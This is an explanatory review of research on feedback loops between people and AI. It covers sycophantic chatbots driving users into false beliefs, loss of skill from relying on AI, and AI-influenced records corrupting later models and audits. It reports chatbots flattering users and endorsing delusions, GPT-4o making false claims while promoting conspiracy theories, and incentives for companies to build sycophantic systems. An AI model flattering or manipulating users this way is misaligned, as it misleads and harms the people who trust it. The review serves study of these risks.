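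The judge's beliefs are still accurate, however, because half of the people she convicts are guilty, as she expects. Similarly, an informed user who starts at 50% and reasons correctly about her source can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. The much higher rates, up to 50%, come from the naive user, who is certain that the chatbot is impartial and never reconsiders. She calculates perfectly but from a false description of the chatbot, so she is "ideal" only in a limited sense. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase in risk could affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

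### What the assumptions leave out

The outcome depends heavily on what the user believes at the start. If she is already 88% sure that the vaccine is safe, even a chatbot that always flatters her will make her certain of the false view in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, because she is usually right when it agrees with her. In this model, agreeable chatbots make people surer of what they already tend to believe, whether or not it is true.

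That makes it hard to explain delusions that begin with an idea the person would once have found absurd. People may talk about an idea more often than their belief in it would suggest. Someone who gives a strange theory a 1% chance might raise it in every message because it fascinates her. If the chatbot supported it each time, 23 replies would take her from 1% to over 99%. The user in Chandra's model can't behave like this, because she always states opinions in proportion to her belief.

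She also never deliberately asks for the other side. If she alternated between saying "safe" and "dangerous", regardless of what she believed, the flattering replies would cancel out and the honest ones would still favour the truth. Over time she would tend to find the truth, unless the chatbot flattered her every time.

She also doesn't hear from anyone else. If she did, ordinary outside evidence might not be enough to offset the chatbot's flattery. On average, three out of five outside facts like those in the model support the truth and two oppose it, a net gain of one, so it would take about five facts to offset one flattering reply. A decisive piece of evidence, such as a doctor's detailed rebuttal, could count for much more.

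Checking a chatbot's answers should help the user, but it may also change how companies design chatbots. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best with a chatbot that is sycophantic in some of its answers, even if users don't reward agreement. If users check all answers equally often, it does best with a chatbot that exaggerates away from what they believe. This result is theoretical, and there is more direct evidence for other explanations of sycophancy, such as training on users' ratings.

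The restriction to two possible beliefs seems to matter less. Batista and Griffiths allowed any number of possible guesses in their analysis of a chatbot that produces examples as if the user's current guess were true. They proved that if many users talk to such a chatbot, the average belief in each guess stays exactly where it started, even as individual users become more certain. If everyone starts out 70% sure of the truth, about 70% of them eventually become certain of it and 30% of something else, although the chatbot has given them no information about the world.

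### A model with a tipping point

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as a quantity that changes continuously, as a physicist might. Let H be the logarithm of the odds of the false view, so that H is 0 at 50% and positive when the person favours the false view. In the simplest case, where the person has no prior leaning, H changes at the rate

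dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the feedback from the chatbot. Its strength, a, is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how strongly she responds to flattery. The second term is her natural tendency to return to 50%, and r sets its strength. Near zero, sinh(H) is close to H, but it grows much faster than H far from zero.

Near 50%, the expression is therefore about (a − 2r)H. Any leaning fades if a is less than 2r, but if a is greater than 2r, even a slight leaning grows until the second term is as large as the first. With r = 0.5, the tipping point is a = 1. At a = 0.8, the person returns to 50%, while at a = 2 she ends up about 90% sure of one view or the other.

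This seems to contradict Chandra's finding that even slight flattery increases the risk. Part of the difference is that Chandra and colleagues count a spiral even if the user would later recover. Their model has a tipping point too. When the user is nearly certain of the false view, most replies support it only if the chatbot flatters her more than about a sixth of the time. Below that rate, the honest replies tend to draw her away from that view. Chandra's user also never forgets a fact, while beliefs in Ghosh's model weaken on their own.

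Ghosh and colleagues then add outside evidence as a constant push towards the truth. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, a push of 0.5 lowers the person's certainty in the false view only from 90% to 87%. Above about 0.9, she abandons the false belief and becomes more than 90% sure of the truth. If this is realistic, someone could seem unmoved by weeks of patient argument shortly before she changes her mind.

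A chatbot that cites only sources supporting the user has the opposite effect. The more she believes, the more its citations strengthen her belief, which is the same as increasing a. To detect such a chatbot, Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several new conversations, each leaning slightly in a different direction, and checking whether the evidence it offers in one conflicts with the evidence it offers in another.

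Nobody has measured a or r in real people, and some of the model's conclusions are built into its assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user as someone who barely responds to flattery, so this user is safe by assumption. Chandra and colleagues worked out what an informed user would infer and found that some risk remained. Later models add more detail. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) includes an outside influence on the user. It also describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot adjusts how sycophantic it is to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral.

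### Tests on real people

Experiments have tested parts of these models. The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle resembles Chandra's truthful flatterer, because its examples fitted the real rule and could mislead only through which ones it chose. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose when the chatbot chose examples to fit their guess and fell when it chose examples to contradict it. This supports the first steps of a spiral, but each person saw only two new examples, so the experiment can't show whether confidence would have kept rising.

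Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the effect of telling a chatbot to use only accurate arguments. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. When GPT-4o argued in favour, belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points out of 100. With the accuracy instruction, belief rose by 4.6 points, and the share of the model's claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

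Part of that improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to promote the theory, often because it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before. This fits Chandra's model, which predicts that a rule against falsehoods reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. But GPT-4o was told to persuade participants whatever they said, so the experiment tested the selective use of facts, not the feedback loop.

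Costello and colleagues also found that the new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the ordinary version of GPT-4o had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This shows that a single strong correction can have a large effect, although participants were also told that the first chatbot had misled them, which few users outside an experiment would be.

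The evidence against spirals comes mainly from Conlon and Schwardmann, whose ordinary chatbot argued mostly for the side the user already leaned towards. The naive user in Chandra's model would have taken these arguments as evidence that she was right and become more certain. Instead, participants who had leaned opposite ways ended up closer together, and even the more sycophantic version of the chatbot didn't drive them further apart.

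Real people therefore seem less naive than the model's user, at least about investments, taxes and sharing money, perhaps because they allow for flattery. But the participants talked to the chatbot for at most four minutes about each decision before moving on to an unrelated one, so a belief had little chance to grow. *Invisible Saboteurs* provides weaker evidence from 24 novices, whose wrong beliefs about a technical subject changed to neutral or correct ones more often when the chatbot was less sycophantic. Each novice gave 24 of the 576 ratings, so the result is less certain than if each rating had come from a different person.

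The best data on conversations as long as those in the simulations are the chat logs of the 19 people described earlier. Mehta and colleagues fitted two statistical models to these logs, one in which the chatbot only echoed the user's delusions and one in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other. The second model fitted much better. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on them.

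The chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest influence, and Chandra's model leaves them out. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while each of the other influences raised the odds by less than half. Chandra's chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it changes its position as soon as she changes hers. A real chatbot may keep defending what it said earlier, even after the user starts to doubt it.

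These logs show which messages tend to follow which, but they don't prove that one caused the other. The 19 people were far from typical users. Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to cause delusions in an experiment. Researchers could instead use a harmless question, such as the rule behind a number sequence, and randomly assign people to chatbots that flatter them to different degrees over many more rounds.

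## How reliance on AI affects the skills needed to check it

The user in Chandra's model never gets better or worse at judging what a chatbot tells her, but real people might. People usually need some skill at a task to spot a chatbot's mistakes, and they don't practise the task when the chatbot does it for them. If their skill fades, they find the chatbot's answers harder to check and its help more attractive, so they practise even less.

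Good evidence shows that people who get answers from AI learn less from a task than people who do it themselves. The evidence that AI erodes existing skills is weaker and conflicting, and nobody has measured the whole feedback loop in the same people.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Long before chatbots, the psychologist Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automation can erode the skills people need when it fails, drawing on the work of people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Engineers automate the routine work and keep a human operator for the rare failure. But controlling a plant by hand takes practice. An experienced operator brings it smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. After years of watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may have become a novice again, yet has to take over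 when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running.

Bainbridge made a similar point about knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would have no chance to learn.

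A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check that the computer is right. If she can't follow its calculations, she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A chatbot's user is often better off, because she can take her time and look things up. But a user who can't program is in much the same position as the operator when she has to check code the chatbot wrote.

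Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper is an argument supported by earlier studies of operators, and it doesn't measure how fast skills fade or how much the loss affects safety.

### How losing skill makes deference more sensible

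The loop can occur even if nobody is lazy. Suppose again that an AI is right about 90 of 100 job applicants, and that its mistakes and the manager's are independent. The table shows how often the manager and the AI disagree if she becomes less skilled.

| Applicants she would judge correctly alone | Disagreements with the AI | Disagreements in which she is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 | 9 (50%) |
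| 80 | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| 70 | 34 | 7 (21%) |
| 60 | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| 50 | 50 | 5 (10%) |

As her skill declines, she has more disagreements with the AI to look into, and fewer of them are the AI's mistakes. In the bottom row of the table, the AI is wrong in 10% of disagreements, the same as its error rate across all applicants, so a disagreement doesn't make it any more likely that the AI is wrong. The less skilled she is, the more reason she has to defer to the AI, and deferring further reduces her practice.

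Whether this happens depends on how much practice she really loses and how quickly her skill fades without it. Both are open to measurement.

### Practising with AI, then working without it

Worse performance after losing access to AI doesn't by itself show that people have lost a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites research in which non-technical consultants did better at data science with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they no longer had it. They did worse without AI because they had never had the skill themselves. To show that AI has weakened a skill, researchers have to compare people's unaided work with their own earlier unaided work, or with the work of similar people who didn't use AI.

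*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) made the second comparison with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to the broadcaster KQED, teachers first went over a topic the students had already met. Each class then practised with an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor or neither, assigned at random. The study used four 90-minute sessions. Both AI systems ran on GPT-4, but the tutor had extra instructions meant to protect learning. Afterwards, everyone took a test without AI.

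| | Grades in practice, compared with no AI | Grades in the test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| AI tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

The percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 60 marks in the test, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students had used the chatbot as a crutch. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who practised with the tutor more than doubled their practice grades but apparently learned no more than students without AI. A teacher who judged either group by its practice would have greatly overestimated what the students could do alone.

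A smaller experiment shows the same error of judgement. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five rules. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an "AI", and then alone again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object but deducted points. When the researchers used the middle stage to predict people's final speed and accuracy, their predictions were too high for people who had used the button and too low for those who hadn't.

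Everyone got better at the puzzles, but people with cheap access to the help button improved least. Their rate rose by 1.3 correct objects per minute from start to end, compared with almost 2 for people without the button. The comparison was randomised, but the evidence is weak because the difference passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people with cheap access took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people without the button.

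Wu and colleagues also found that people who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. That fits the idea that AI harms learning by replacing effort. But the researchers didn't assign people to work longer before asking, and those who did may already have been quicker learners.

### Giving up sooner

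Using AI may also make people less willing to work on a problem alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants practised fractions or answered reading questions, and half of them could use GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem without penalty.

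| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. To fix this, they tested everyone beforehand in the second experiment, and the loss shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

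In each experiment, the gap between the groups in problems skipped was about half the gap in problems solved. So even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up explains only about half of the loss. The rest might come from lack of practice, since the people without AI had just worked through up to a dozen similar problems themselves. A 15-minute session is unlikely to have made adults forget how fractions work.

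Participants earned nothing for right answers, and some may simply have resented losing the AI. Researchers would need to repeat the test a day later to see whether the effect outlasts the session. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work starts to feel slow. If so, each use would make the next more tempting, even if the person's skill stayed the same. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

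In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may be due to differences between the people rather than to the hints. Those who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, which is 12 points more than the group that never had it. Neither group got help from AI, so this gap presumably reflects the kind of person who ignores an AI when one is available. It is twice the 6-point effect of having AI in the randomised comparison.

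### Doctors before, during and after AI

Bainbridge's argument concerns experts as well as people who are still learning, such as students and puzzle solvers. The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused this, it is a serious loss after a very short time. But the study was not randomised, and differences in the patients or the season could also explain the change.

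Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors performed 5,013 examinations in total. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
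| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who are used to the AI's markings may search less actively on days without them, then start searching actively again once the AI is permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was marking the image.

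The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. AI never improved their results, so they may hardly have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

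The two explanations have different implications for a hospital. If doctors lose a skill, the hospital has to retrain them. If they only search less carefully while they are used to having AI, the danger comes from switching between working with and without it, for example when the system is down for a morning.

### Skills that people never acquire

To study people learning something new, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 experienced programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of tools for Python programming that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

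The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

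The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. These questions were the closest the quiz came to checking an AI's work, though participants didn't check any AI-written code in them. Programmers without AI had to fix more errors during the tasks, which probably taught them more about how Trio fails.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

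| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
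| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the table can't establish which method is best. But it does make it less likely that all AI use prevents learning, because two people who had the AI write their code learned a lot, apparently by asking about the code afterwards.

The largest body of evidence comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require them to read and adjust a plot on the screen. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems over 11 quarters. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, but did not fall among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

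In supervised college placement tests, students didn't speed up on word problems, and their odds of answering one correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same 11 quarters. That would lower a 70% success rate to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85%, which would raise 70% to 81%. It is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would make them better at word problems only in unsupervised tests.

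These records don't show who used AI. The study times and test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether a particular student who copied an answer later failed a question. The estimated fall in test performance rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The records are still better evidence about ordinary studying than a short experiment, because they cover students' normal work over almost three years.

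The damage may last beyond the day of the lesson. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates took a test several weeks after studying, and those who had studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse than the others.

### Surveys and brain recordings

Surveys reach people in ordinary jobs and courses, but they are a poor guide to cause and effect. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students about their use of AI and their habits of thought. Students who used AI more reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less desire to understand the material. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection than students with average use, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the desire to understand.

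Choudhuri and colleagues propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use of AI weakens students' habits of thought and this makes them rely on AI even more. Their data fit this idea, but would also fit if AI had no effect on students' thinking and those less inclined to work things out used it more. Suppose that 100 students like to work things out and 100 don't, and that 20 of the first group and 60 of the second use AI heavily. Only 25% of the heavy users then like to work things out, compared with 67% of the others. A heavy workload could also lead students both to use AI and to reflect less. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed each student only once, and they describe their results as associations.

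Another weakness is that people may not report their habits accurately. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

A survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025) has similar limits. Choudhuri and colleagues summarise it as showing that workers with more confidence in AI put less critical thought into their tasks. Confidence may make people careless, but people may also feel confident in AI on routine tasks that need little thought, in which case thinking less is not a concern.

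*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. People who used ChatGPT showed less activity in networks associated with creativity and mental control, remembered less of what they had written, and felt less ownership of it.

This is what one would expect of people who did less of the writing. Recordings made while people use ChatGPT can't show whether it has a lasting effect, so Kosmyna and colleagues needed to test its users without it. They did so in a fourth session, but only 18 people took part, split between those who gave up ChatGPT and those who tried it for the first time. Liu and colleagues class the study among those limited to small samples. The study gives little support to claims that ChatGPT damages the brain. The trials by Bastani and by Liu are much better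 evidence that using AI harms unaided work.

### AI that helps people learn

Some uses of AI improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those without help improved by less than 2%. Help written by human tutors led to smaller gains, but the difference could have been due to chance.

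Unlike Bastani's ordinary chatbot, this help was designed for teaching. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reaches a similar view from a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students. The programme's rules barred the AI from supplying answers in place of students' own work and required it to focus on strategy and reflection. The paper concludes that AI can support students' ability to manage their own learning under such rules.

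So a design that makes people do the work can avoid the harm and sometimes produce better results than no help at all. But a student who wants the answer can usually open another chatbot. The students in Bastani's experiment practised in class with the version their group had received, but at home, those who would benefit most from a strict tutor may be the least inclined to use it. Even under supervision, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI in one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after clearer warnings.

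### Skills that people may no longer need

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division, and a manager who never has to work without AI may not care how well she would do alone. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz partly because they expect that remembering exact commands will matter less as AI improves, while finding errors and understanding how a program works will still matter.

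Checking an AI's work is also less valuable when the AI is more accurate. Consider a manager whose accuracy in judging job applicants falls from 80% to 60%. If the AI is wrong about ten applicants in 100, she will judge six of those ten correctly, on average, instead of eight. If the AI is wrong about only two in 100, she will judge an average of 1.2 of them correctly instead of 1.6. She may reasonably decide that her time is better spent on something else.

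Bainbridge would reply that the remaining mistakes tend to be in the hard parts of a job, because automation takes away the easy parts. The operator is left to handle the hard parts with less practice. Automatic alarms can do some of the checking, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. A skill can also matter because other skills build on it. Liu and colleagues accept that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra.

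*Faster Completion, Less Learning* claims that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made people much more efficient without a comparable loss of knowledge. It argues that a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can take over the whole problem. That is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for the earlier tools. Choudhuri and colleagues mention some contrary evidence, the "Google effect", in which people remembered information less well when they believed they could find it online. People seem to have adapted without much harm, perhaps because it is easier to manage without remembering a fact than without knowing how to judge one.

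### Following the same people round the loop

Several studies have measured the same people's unaided skill before and after they used AI. Wu and colleagues took both measurements within about an hour, and Liu's second experiment did so within 15 minutes. Pedersen and colleagues' trial ran for about three and a half years and found no lasting change. These studies test the middle step of the loop, which is whether using AI reduces skill.

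Hardly anyone has measured the other half of the loop, which is how losing skill affects the way people use AI. No study covered here tested whether people who had lost skill through using AI then missed more of its mistakes, or whether losing skill led them to use AI more. Shen and Tamkin came closest to testing the first by asking participants about errors in code, but they tested them only once, on a skill the participants had just begun to learn.

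The only account of the whole loop is self-reported. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long project, with three surveys and four focus groups. The teachers encouraged them to use AI. Some students described letting it make more and more decisions until they had a program they didn't understand. They couldn't fix it themselves, so they needed AI even more. Several felt ashamed of this and lost interest in the work.

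Other students got out of the loop. They learned more about the technology they used, had the AI work in small steps that they could test, and asked it to explain its code. They said that looser deadlines and teaching on how to work with AI gave them room to do this. These are recollections from one course without a comparison group, so they can't show how common it is for students to get stuck in the loop or to get out of it.

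Companies' records of AI use don't fill the gap because, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they show people using the expertise they already have, but not whether they are gaining any. A skilled programmer who saves an hour and a beginner who learns nothing may look much the same in these records. Fan therefore proposes linking people's records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. To test the rest of the loop, researchers could also plant a few mistakes in the AI's answers each month and record how often people catch them and how often they choose to ask for help.

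## How decisions shaped by AI become data for later AI

When staff use AI to make decisions, the decisions go into their organisation's records. The organisation may later use those records to check the AI or to train a new one. If the AI shaped the decisions, the organisation can then mistake the AI's errors for human judgement.

Suppose a company has an AI label 1,000 expense claims as acceptable or suspicious, and reviewers confirm or change each label. In 80% of cases, they adopt the AI's label without reading the claim. In the other 20%, they read the claim and agree with the AI 70% of the time. The records then show agreement in

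0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94%

of cases. If the reviewers had read every claim and agreed at the same rate, the figure would have been 70%. They would have disagreed with the AI about 300 claims, but the records contain only 60 disagreements.

An auditor who sees 94% agreement may conclude that the AI hardly needs supervision and give reviewers even less time. The figure also barely falls if the AI gets worse. If agreement on the claims that reviewers read falls from 70% to 60%, overall agreement falls only to 92%.

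Suppose the company tests two new systems against these records. One copies the old AI exactly and scores 94%. The other always gives the label a careful reviewer would. It matches all 200 labels that reviewers chose after reading the claim, but only 560 of the 800 they copied from the old AI, so it scores 76%. The company would reject the better system because it didn't repeat the old one's mistakes.

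The company could avoid this by having reviewers label a random sample of claims before they see the AI's answer. Recording which claims reviewers read would also help, but less, because they probably choose the ones that look odd.

### Errors that the usual measure misses

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a more dangerous version of this loop with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients. A model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctors trust it, they may give painkillers instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The next model then learns from a record in which the prediction came true. To imitate this, the researchers changed "survived" to "died" in the records whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor believed it.

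At the start, the model raised a false alarm for 20% of patients who would survive. When doctors believed every prediction, this rate kept rising as the researchers updated the model, but the AUC, the most common measure of such models, hardly changed. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor. If the model raises everybody's predicted risk, the order of the patients stays the same and so does the AUC, but more survivors cross the threshold for an alarm.

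Updating a model is normally good practice, but the feedback loop made it harmful. A model updated every year did better than one trained only on the earliest data when there was no loop, but worse when there was. The false alarms rose more slowly when doctors believed fewer of the predictions. The researchers tried three remedies, and the best was to exclude from the training data every new patient the model had predicted would die.

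Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. The patients were real, but the researchers invented the doctors' responses, and few doctors would withdraw treatment because of a single score.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The AI in the expense example affected only the labels, while the AI in the hospital example also affected what happened to the patients. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge higher interest to applicants it considers risky. The higher payments make them more likely to default, and the bank fits its next model to those defaults.

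They write the retraining rule as

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the current model, and D(θₜ) is the data produced when the bank uses it. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a model is about one case, Z, and E means the average over all cases. The next model is the one that has the smallest average error on the data that the current model helped to create.

Suppose 60% of a very risky group would default if the bank ignored its predictions, and each percentage point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50% raises the actual default rate by 0.3 points. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows an example by Perdomo and colleagues.

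| Model | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 63% |
| Second | 63% | 63.9% |
| Third | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| After many rounds | 64.3% | 64.3% |

Eventually the predictions match the outcomes, so retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. An auditor who compared its predictions with the outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the model causes about four extra defaults per 100 borrowers.

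A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one either. If the bank predicted a 75% default rate, the actual rate would rise to 67.5%. The predictions would be too high, but their average squared error would be slightly smaller than at the stable point, because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. A bank that cared only about this measure would do better by driving more customers into default.

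Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers, γ and β, describe the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, which limits how far the best model moves when the data change. When β is large, even a small change in the data can move it a long way. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below one. In the bank example, each retraining shrinks the distance to 30% of what it was.

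When outcomes react too strongly to a model's predictions, the predictions may never stabilize, even with repeated retraining. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, so every driver takes it and it jams. The app is retrained on this result and predicts a jam, so drivers avoid the road, it clears, and the cycle repeats.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that outside these conditions, a single stable model may not exist or may be infeasible to compute. However, it proves that many algorithms that update continually still reach a form of stability, however the data change in response to the model. For AI trained partly on the output of earlier AI, the review *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a proof that retraining stabilises if the share of generated data is small enough.

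These results are about whether a model stops changing, which it can do while still biased. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining a model on data that includes its own outputs can make it more useful while also amplifying its biases.

### Sending police where the records point

An organisation's records can also mislead when AI decides where its staff look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. In the paper's model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record for each. The officer records only crimes in the area visited.

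They took their starting numbers from two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. They estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first should get 56.7% of the visits. The table shows the model over three rounds of 100 days. For simplicity, it uses averages and updates the share of visits only once per round.

| | Records in first area | Records in second area | Share of next visits to first area |
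|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 609 | 379 | 61.6% |
| After 100 days | 836 | 487 | 63.2% |
| After 200 days | 1,070 | 591 | 64.4% |
| After 300 days | 1,307 | 691 | 65.4% |

In the first round, the officer records 227 crimes in about 62 days in the first area and 108 in 38 days in the second. The first area has 56.7% of the crime but supplies 68% of the new records. The officer finds more crime there partly because more occurs and partly because of the extra visits, but the software treats the whole difference as evidence of more crime.

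The drift is slow at first but doesn't stop. In simulations of 1,000 days, in which old records also gradually expired, the model ended up sending the officer only to the first area. Ensign and colleagues prove that even a small difference between the areas is enough to cause this. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, all visits eventually go to the second. If the chances are equal, the long-run split depends on luck and the initial records.

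Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is sent. If these reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries, the long-run share of visits to the first area is about 60% in the model. That is still too high, but much closer to 56.7% than to 100%. This estimate assumes that residents report crime equally well in both areas, whether or not they see police there.

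To correct the data, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the officer's discoveries, each with a probability equal to the chance that the software would send the officer to that area. In the first round, the police would discard 61.6% of the 227 records from the first area, keeping 87, and 38.4% of the 108 from the second, keeping 67. The first area would then supply 56.7% of the new records, the correct share. The police could get the same result without discarding any records by giving less weight to crimes from areas they visit often.

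This correction removes only the effect of how often officers visit. If they stop more people per visit in one area, or overlook more there, the records will still be wrong.

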